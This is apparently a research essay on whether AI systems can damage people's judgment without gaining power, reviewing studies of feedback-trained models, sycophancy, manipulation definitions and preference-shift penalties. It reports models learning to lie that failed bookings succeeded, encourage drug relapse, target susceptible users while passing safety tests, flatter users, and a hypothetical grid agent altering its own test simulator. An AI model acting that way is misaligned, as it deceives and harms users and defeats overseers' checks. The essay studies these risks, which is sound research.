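An AI system might ruin people's judgment without seeking power. If it is rewarded when people click, approve or say they are satisfied, it can get more reward by changing the people. The change may not help it pursue any other goal, in which case a measure of its power could miss the change. The defence of power-based measures, however, assumes that a system would ruin people's judgment only to gain power.

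### Making a user easier to please

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that any system trained with human feedback could improve its performance by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose the town's delivery assistant also answers one resident's questions, one a day for 100 days, and earns 1 point for each answer she approves. If it answers honestly, she approves 70% of the answers, because some contain unwelcome news. It could instead spend the first 20 days persuading her that her newspaper and her friends are unreliable. She finds this tiresome and approves only half of those answers. Afterwards she has nothing to check the assistant against, so she approves 95% of its answers.

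| Plan | First 20 days | Next 80 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her well | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Make her easier to please | 10 | 76 | 86 |

The second plan loses points at first and earns more in total than the first only if the assistant's reward covers more than 36 days. Over 100 days it earns 16 points more, although the resident is much worse off. The assistant is no better at reaching the far bank, charging its batteries or visiting streets, so attainable utility preservation with those three auxiliary goals gives a penalty of zero.

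Turner's revised penalty works better here because it counts increases in the assistant's ability to earn reward for its own task. If the assistant waits a day, it loses one later day of 95% approval, or 0.95 points. A day of persuasion leaves it able to earn 0.45 points more than a day of waiting would, so each day of persuasion scores 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.47. The penalty for twenty such days is about 9.5μ points, so any μ above about 1.7 cancels the gain. But the penalty still misses immediate reward. If the resident approves 90% of flattering answers without becoming any easier to please later, flattery earns 90 points and the penalty is zero.

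The resident's uncritical approval is power only in a narrow sense, though a defender of the conjecture might call it a form of power. An agent that wanted electricity or parcels would get nothing from someone who merely approves its answers. The distinction is less clear if she also starts doing what the assistant tells her.

### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues studied this incentive in a system that recommends news articles and is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. The system can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the system would not learn to act on it, and they show that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can cause the system to learn to do so.

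Their simplest test is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. An agent trained to care only about the current round should defect, and ordinary training methods produced agents that did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Nobody had trained them to care about later rounds, but copies that happened to cooperate scored better and so survived.

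The same thing happened in a toy news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the system showed them, and those who disliked the top article used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so the less accurate recommenders weren't exploiting the incentive.

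Krueger and colleagues designed their simulated readers to be changeable, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people. It does show that even a very simple system can exploit such changes. The recommender was a tiny neural network that chose which type of article to put at the top of a page, and it had no way to acquire money, access or protection from being switched off. The researchers also tried rotating copies of the system between audiences, so that no copy would benefit from having changed its own readers. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

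### Targeting the few who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

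The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. When simulated users asked for support in returning to drugs or violence and rewarded it for agreeing, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

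The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It recognized the susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't explicitly call them gullible.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and any trust the model gained was useless to it afterwards, so a desire for lasting power can't explain what it learned. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that systems learn to damage people's judgment only when doing so brings them power, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

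Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing in safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

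The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real people. Williams and colleagues designed these users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that only a small fraction of real users would need to respond this way for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it. Rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps did not make its behaviour noticeably worse, but the training was unstable, so this result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce.

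### Approval as a training signal in real products

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much of the effect came from the ratings alone. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term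 feedback".

OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable ratings. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

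Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have led them to adopt a false belief, but well below-average ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending a message that didn't sound like them. A system trained on these ratings would learn to avoid harms that people notice quickly, but it could learn to cause less noticeable ones.

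Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as telling a user whether to leave a partner without asking what the user wants. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected those the preference model rated highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This preference model therefore encouraged such replies less than the raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

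Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with this potential rose over the year, though it stayed below 10%. They couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, in the users, or in which users chose to give ratings. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and it seldom invented falsehoods. Users often asked for this agreement and built on it. This pattern could arise without the system planning to change anyone.

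### How much flattery affects people

The newest studies all find that current models flatter people, but their estimates of the harm differ. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Science* in March 2026. When people asked for advice about their own conduct, human advisers told them they were right 39% of the time, and 11 AI models did so about 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum in which most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

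In an experiment with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering AI made participants more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants still trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than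 without the AI. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

A version told to flatter more brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that flattery was not increasing over time. They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the replies.

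The two experiments partly measured different things. The Stanford experiment compared a flattering AI with one told not to flatter. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this doesn't show whether people would have done better without any AI. The experiment also concerned quarrels, and people want to be told they are right about a quarrel more than about a share price forecast.

The reassuring results may also miss the worst cases. The comparison with other models used only first replies, but Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of distorted beliefs usually grew over a conversation. The average could hide harm to a vulnerable minority. If the AI narrowed disagreement by 0.25 standard deviations for 98% of people and widened it by 1.25 for the other 2%, the average would still be a narrowing of 0.22 standard deviations.

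Flattery scores are an unreliable guide too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites one finding that asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time, and another that scores change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. The researchers had given it a hidden aim, so the experiment is better evidence of its ability to manipulate people than of whether it would do so unprompted.

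### A theorem about catastrophe that doesn't mention power

None of these studies involves a catastrophe. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, concerns much more capable agents and how much information a designer would have to give such an agent to make its goal safe.

In the model, the designer has true preferences r* over outcomes and gives the agent an approximate goal r̂. The agent knows its environment and chooses the plan that scores best on r̂. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if the result is to be safe on average, the goal must satisfy

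I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the goal contains about the designer's preferences. V is the lowest value that counts as safe. The value v is slightly above what people could expect from an agent pursuing a goal unrelated to their preferences. D measures how far apart the two values are:

D(V ‖ v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

Finally, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. It is usually tiny, because circumstances rule out most exact outcomes. The designer's goal therefore has to rank safe outcomes highly in many different circumstances, rather than describe just one, and it must cover roughly 1/p alternatives.

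If V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the goal needs at least 4,000 bits of information about the designer's preferences. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could plausibly collect. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

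The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The goal depends only on outcomes and stays fixed.
- The agent finds the best possible plan for that goal.
- Preferences are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- Knowing how much people like one outcome reveals nothing about how much they like another.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second version of the theorem allows preferences to be identical within groups of similar outcomes, but still assumes they are unrelated across groups. Human preferences are more regular than that, so a designer might need much less information than the theorem implies.

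According to the paper, when a very capable agent searches for the outcome that scores best on a flawed goal, it will probably find one that people consider terrible. This argument does not assume that the agent seeks power. In the paper's electricity-grid example, an agent rewarded for reducing outages loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. It risks a huge blackout without trying to take over the grid company. Similarly, an agent scored by human approval could manipulate the users who judge it instead of improving its work.

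However, the theorem doesn't refute the catastrophic convergence conjecture, because it doesn't describe the plans that lead to bad outcomes, and most of those plans might involve gaining power along the way. It also doesn't directly cover today's chatbots, which companies stop training before release. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems behave as if they were still pursuing a fixed goal.

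As one remedy, they suggest that an agent keep learning what people want as it works, so that designers can correct its goal. This would relax the theorem's assumption of a fixed goal, but an agent rewarded for satisfying the preferences people express would again have a reason to change those preferences.

### Whether such harms last without power

Defenders of power-based measures can accept all this evidence and reply that the harms are mild and correctable. A system that flatters people but has no power can't stop them from leaving or stop its developer from replacing it. To make the damage permanent, it would have to resist correction. That requires power, so the measure would register the step that makes the harm catastrophic.

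The GPT-4o episode supports this reply. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and nothing suggests that the model tried to prevent this. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that people partly correct for flattery on their own. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings after talking to it than less frequent users did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence grew with use.

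But restoring an old model doesn't return its users to their earlier beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of Claude conversations, about one in 2,100, that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The researchers saw only single conversations, so some users may have changed their minds later.

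The reply also depends on somebody noticing the harm and wanting to correct it. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model, and the company acted only after deciding that their approval was misleading. A system that changed people more slowly, or harmed only 2% of them, might never prompt such a decision, and it would then have no need to resist being switched off.

On present evidence, the reply seems right about most users but unproven for vulnerable people and long periods of use. A long experiment could help settle this. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to assistants that are identical except that some were rewarded in training for immediate approval and others for how well their advice turned out months later. They would track whether the volunteers could still recognize false claims, how often they consulted other sources, and whether they recovered after switching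 assistants. They would also record whether the assistants gained money, access or protection from shutdown, and report separately on the people most affected.

If people's judgment deteriorated and did not recover while the assistants gained no such power, that would be strong evidence against the assumption behind power-based measures. The assumption would be much easier to defend if people recovered quickly, or if lasting damage appeared only where the assistants had also gained power. Researchers couldn't ethically let serious harm continue for the experiment, but companies could learn something sooner by following up with users from their past trials of more and less flattering models.

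## Telling manipulation from honest information

A useful assistant changes what people believe. An impact measure that counts every change of belief penalizes a teacher as heavily as a liar, which is why misleading the town with one bridge scored the same as informing it. Designers could instead penalize only manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. They would then need a test for manipulation, and that test can't depend on what people care about if the measure is to stay value-agnostic.

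### Cars painted pink

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. Owners will notice that their cars are pink. If noticing counts as a side effect, the AI has a reason to prevent it, for instance by interfering with people's eyesight. If designers instead exempt everything that follows from the completed task, the AI could use paint full of tiny machines that copy themselves, because whatever the machines do next also follows from the painting.

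When an AI paints a car, people would accept the owner noticing but not the release of self-copying machines. A rule based on that reaction uses information about values, which impact measures were supposed to do without. Yudkowsky considered a rule that doesn't need this information, which allows a consequence if most ways of doing the task lead to it. Almost any way of painting a car lets the owner notice, and very few release self-copying machines. The rule works less well for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because people want it to release as little radiation as possible, even if a typical shutdown would release more.

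An assistant that answers questions is a harder case because its task is to change beliefs. The rule about typical consequences would compare its answer with the answers people usually get. In the town, where 60% of residents believe the false claim G, the usual answer may well be wrong, and the rule would then penalize a correct answer.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known example of an AI changing beliefs for the better comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied with counterevidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the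 rest as misleading.

The journal *Science* later warned readers that the researchers had applied the study's screening rules inconsistently and that the public data contained stray rows (summarized in Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

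The original team has also repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale when they discussed it with the AI, and by 1.4 points when they discussed something unrelated. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that similar conversations reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans.

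A measure that counts belief change would penalize these conversations about as heavily as misleading ones. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, where people started out unsure, belief rose 13.6 points when the AI argued for a theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting only large changes would penalize the conversations against a theory more than those for it, since belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

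### Whether every statement is true

Penalizing only false statements would miss manipulation that uses true ones, though designers might favor the rule because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what anyone wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple counterexample in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

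Selected truths can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a safe bridge fails 10% of its inspections, an unsafe one fails 50%, and a resident thinks her town's bridge is equally likely to be either. The bridge has failed 2 of its 20 inspections. If an AI assistant mentions only the two failures and she takes them for the whole record, the odds that the bridge is unsafe become (0.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 25 to 1, and she is 96% sure of it. The 18 passes would multiply those odds by (0.5 ÷ 0.9)¹⁸, so if she saw the full record she would put the chance below 0.1%.

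Something like this may have happened in the conspiracy experiments. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims in its case for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model still raised belief in the theories by about 4.6 points, although nearly all of them were false. The remaining false claims may account for some of that effect, and selective use of accurate claims may account for the rest.

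The test also misclassifies innocent mistakes, which are false but not manipulative. Designers could improve it by comparing what a person ends up believing with what the full evidence supports. But nobody can report everything, so the designers would have to decide which omissions matter, and that depends partly on what the listener cares about.

### Whether the influence is hidden

Many definitions of manipulation depend on concealment. Daniel Susser and colleagues, whose account Carroll and colleagues cite, define it as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that steer a user towards a hidden objective. Concealment matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may not be able to resist it.

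But honest information can also come without a declared purpose. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points among participants whose instructions didn't mention that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 9.1 points among those who knew in advance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so disclosure may have had a small effect. On a strict covertness test, the AI manipulated only the first group, although both groups heard the same kind of argument and responded in much the same way.

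In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how the manipulation works. A gambler who understands how a slot machine keeps him playing may still gamble away his rent money. Carroll and colleagues disagree. They would call open influence either persuasion, if the person accepts it, or coercion, if the person doesn't. The gambler fits neither label well, since he wishes he could stop but nobody has taken away his other options.

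Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. And because even designers don't fully understand large models, part of how any such model influences people is hidden from everyone.

### What the system gains or intends

Designers could examine the AI system instead of the listener. Carroll and colleagues describe an approach in which designers draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs, to the system's reward. If there is one, the system has an incentive to influence that person.

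Finding the path requires no information about values, but good teachers also have incentives to change beliefs. A program that chooses mathematics exercises to improve pupils' results earns its reward by changing what they believe about mathematics, and would be useless otherwise. The test can also miss a language model that learned manipulative habits from the novels and web pages in its training data but earns no reward from those habits.

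Intent is a narrower criterion. Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidental influence but not teaching, since teachers plan their lessons.

Requiring an intent to *deceive* does exclude honest teachers. A deceiver is usually defined as someone who tries to make another person believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This criterion is the most useful of the value-agnostic ones because it covers both outright liars and people who list real plane crashes to suggest that flying is dangerous. But applying it requires finding out what an AI system believes, and sometimes the system may have no relevant belief. The delivery assistant, for example, might spread F without representing it.

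The philosopher Marcia Baron's account of human manipulators would cover this case. According to Carroll and colleagues, she requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about how they pursue it. But calling someone reckless means judging that they took a risk they shouldn't have, so the criterion is no longer free of norms.

### Whether it works through reasons

Another tradition in philosophy treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs do well by this standard. In *Just the Facts*, the AI lowered belief by only 3.8 points when told to persuade without evidence or argument. When told to inform people and not to persuade them, it lowered belief by 11.6 points, about the same as usual.

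Misleading conversations look much the same as honest ones to the listener. Participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), and considered the two AIs about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues describe one person who began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the person's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a later conversation corrected the inventions. This person seems to have responded to the evidence at each stage, and was misled because GPT-4o's evidence was false.

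Some influence that bypasses reasoning is also widely accepted. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet, for example, may tell a smoker nothing new. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out. Carroll and colleagues note that some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would object that it overrides people's deliberation. Choosing between these views requires a value judgment that weighs autonomy against the lives transplants save.

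### Whether the person would endorse it

Ashton and Franklin would let the people affected decide which changes to their preferences are welcome. They argue that causal analysis alone can't determine this, so a system has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and presumably wouldn't mind a recommender that made this happen. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. People also care how they change, and generally prefer changing through study and experience to being changed by someone else's design.

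This approach uses values, but each person supplies their own, so the designer doesn't have to know them in advance. However, the system can influence those values. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then respect them. The resident whose assistant turned her against her newspaper and friends might well endorse the result. Participants in the conspiracy experiments trusted AI more after either kind of conversation, and the increase was slightly larger after the misleading kind.

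Asking for consent beforehand avoids this problem and works reasonably well for films, whose age ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It works badly for beliefs, because nobody can agree in advance to give up a particular false belief without already suspecting that it is false.

A better test may be whether the influence survives disclosure. After participants in the misleading conversations learned of the deception and heard the false claims rebutted, their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. The honest dialogues still worked when participants knew their purpose, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody tried equally hard to rebut them. Disclosure also helps only people who trust whoever does the disclosing, so if a population had learned to trust a single assistant, that assistant's influence could pass this test while people remained deceived.

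### Legal and company definitions

Lawmakers and companies have had to draw the line anyway, and they combine several of these tests. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which predates the final text, proposes interpreting "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness, but warns against relying too closely on covertness.

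The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because it expects society to be able to defend itself against large-scale misuse, but in a quiet catastrophe people would have lost that ability.

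OpenAI addresses manipulation in only one of its two frameworks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the Preparedness Framework no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", an explanation thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on 1 September.

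OpenAI's other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It does list harmful manipulation, including election interference, but sets no capability levels for it and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but a society could lose its ability to correct false beliefs without either occurring.

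| Definition | Words that call for a value judgment | What remains without them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | manipulative, distort, appreciably, informed, significant harm | changing people's decisions |
| EU code of practice | distortion, high-stakes | deliberately changing behaviour or beliefs |
| Google | manipulative, substantially, high stakes, severe harm | systematically changing beliefs and behaviour |
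| OpenAI | distortion, manipulate, undermine | deliberately changing behaviour |

The last column would include most schools. These words cause little trouble in a law, because judges can interpret them case by case, but an impact measure has to turn them into a number. The Act's ban also applies only if a decision changes, so it may not cover a deception that leaves people believing something false but behaving as before.

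### A few norms or a full account of values

Every test that comes close to separating manipulation from honest information relies on a norm, such as not deceiving people, not hiding facts that matter to them, or not using methods they would reject if they understood them. These norms limit how an assistant may influence a choice without specifying what people should choose. Election opponents can disagree about almost every policy and still agree that neither side should forge documents. A designer could therefore adopt such norms without deciding what makes a society good.

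The conspiracy experiments suggest that even one norm helps a good deal. The instruction to argue truthfully cut the effect of the misleading conversations by roughly two-thirds, while the corrective conversations remained about as effective.

The instruction was short, but GPT-4o could follow it only because it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing which claims are probably true. Much of that knowledge is about facts, but some is about values, because recognizing a misleading omission requires knowing what the listener would want to hear about. For example, an assistant could mislead a borrower by giving true but irrelevant details about a loan and leaving out the interest rate.

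In hard cases, a designer seems to need to know how much people value honesty compared with health or peace of mind, for example to decide whether a frightening picture on a cigarette packet or a comforting lie to a dying patient is justified. Setting the size of the penalty also requires knowing what people value, since a lie about a football score matters less than a lie about a bank.

A cautious designer can avoid many of these decisions by heavily penalizing all apparent manipulation. The assistant would sometimes refuse to help when manipulation would be justified, but it seldom needs to manipulate anyone to deliver parcels or explain a tax form. A heavy penalty on all belief change would stop it from explaining anything. So a few norms about fair influence are probably enough for a strict rule, and a fuller account of human values is needed mainly to decide when to allow exceptions.

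## Measures based on people's beliefs and power

Designers could measure what happens to the people an AI system influences, instead of testing the influence itself for manipulation. They could check whether people's preferences shift, whether their prospects get worse, or how many goals they can still reach. These *human-side measures* suit quiet catastrophes, in which the agent's own abilities may not change. But nobody can observe a belief or a lost opportunity directly, so the agent has to infer them from a model of people, and it is not penalized for harms that the model leaves out.

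### Preferences on their natural course

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers forecast, before releasing a recommender system, how it would change its users' preferences. The method trains a model on records of what an earlier recommender showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each user's preferences and how those preferences change, so designers can simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

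Designers then have to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe" courses that preferences could take and penalize departures from them, which avoids having to define a bad change. The crudest safe course is no change. A better one is the *natural* course, ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody has data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random recommendations.

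They measure the departure as

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]

Here x describes the item the user chose, u describes the user's preferences at that moment, and u_safe describes what those preferences would have been on the safe course. The product x·u is the value of the item to someone with preferences u, and the sum runs over time. D is large when people enjoy things they would have disliked if the recommender had not influenced their preferences.

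The researchers tested the penalty on simulated users whose tastes could settle into patterns that made their choices more predictable, and so more profitable. The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
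| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement by showing people things that were worthless by their original standards. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. The recommender that never planned ahead also shifted preferences, though less, so shortsightedness only partly protects against these shifts.

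These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on a learned model of users, the penalty still worked well. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.2 when the true score was 3.4. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was nearly right. Real users would be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. They also expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users didn't have.

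A designer could apply the same idea to beliefs in the town with one bridge. Suppose a random selection of the messages in circulation would leave belief in F at 10% but lower belief in G from 60% to 40%, because some of those messages correct it. Misleading the residents then departs from the natural course by 50 percentage points, and informing them departs from it by 30. This is better than comparing with no change, which scored both at 50, but it still penalizes the correction. The scores also depend on which messages are in circulation. If most were false, a random selection would make people believe more falsehoods, and the measure would count that as the natural course.

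Carroll later co-wrote the survey of definitions of manipulation and helped run the experiments in which language models learned to target gullible users. This penalty leaves open how to recognize an unwelcome change without first listing the welcome ones, and both projects are relevant to that question.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the agent's motive instead of penalizing the change. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Someone's political beliefs are an example. The designer marks the delicate part, Z, and draws a diagram of causes and effects. The agent then gets credit only for reward that reaches it without passing through Z. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximizes U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is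 how the delicate part develops after that action. A *path-specific* agent maximizes

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken some default action ā.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

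The objective also deals with the 20-day plan to turn a resident against her newspaper and friends, which earned the assistant 86 points of approval, compared with 70 for honest service. If the designer marks her trust in other sources as delicate, the assistant has to score the last 80 days as if she still approved 70% of its answers. The plan is then worth 10 + 56 = 66 points, less than honest service.

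A penalty is less decisive here. Carroll and colleagues used three equally weighted terms. If her original and natural preferences both give 66 points, the manipulative plan would score 86 + 66 + 66 = 218, against 210 for honest service. Honest service would score higher only if the two added terms had a combined weight above 4, instead of 2.

The path-specific objective doesn't discourage harm that brings the agent no benefit. If spreading F wins orders by changing what residents believe, the objective removes the delivery assistant's reason to spread it. But if urgent-sounding messages win orders whether or not residents believe F, and many of those messages happen to repeat F, the assistant will keep sending them and belief in F will rise as a side effect.

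Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this limit by testing their objective in the toy news service built by Krueger and colleagues. The objective slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, so a random baseline isn't neutral. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive seldom does harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. Such stability is least likely in a population that relies on one or two assistants.

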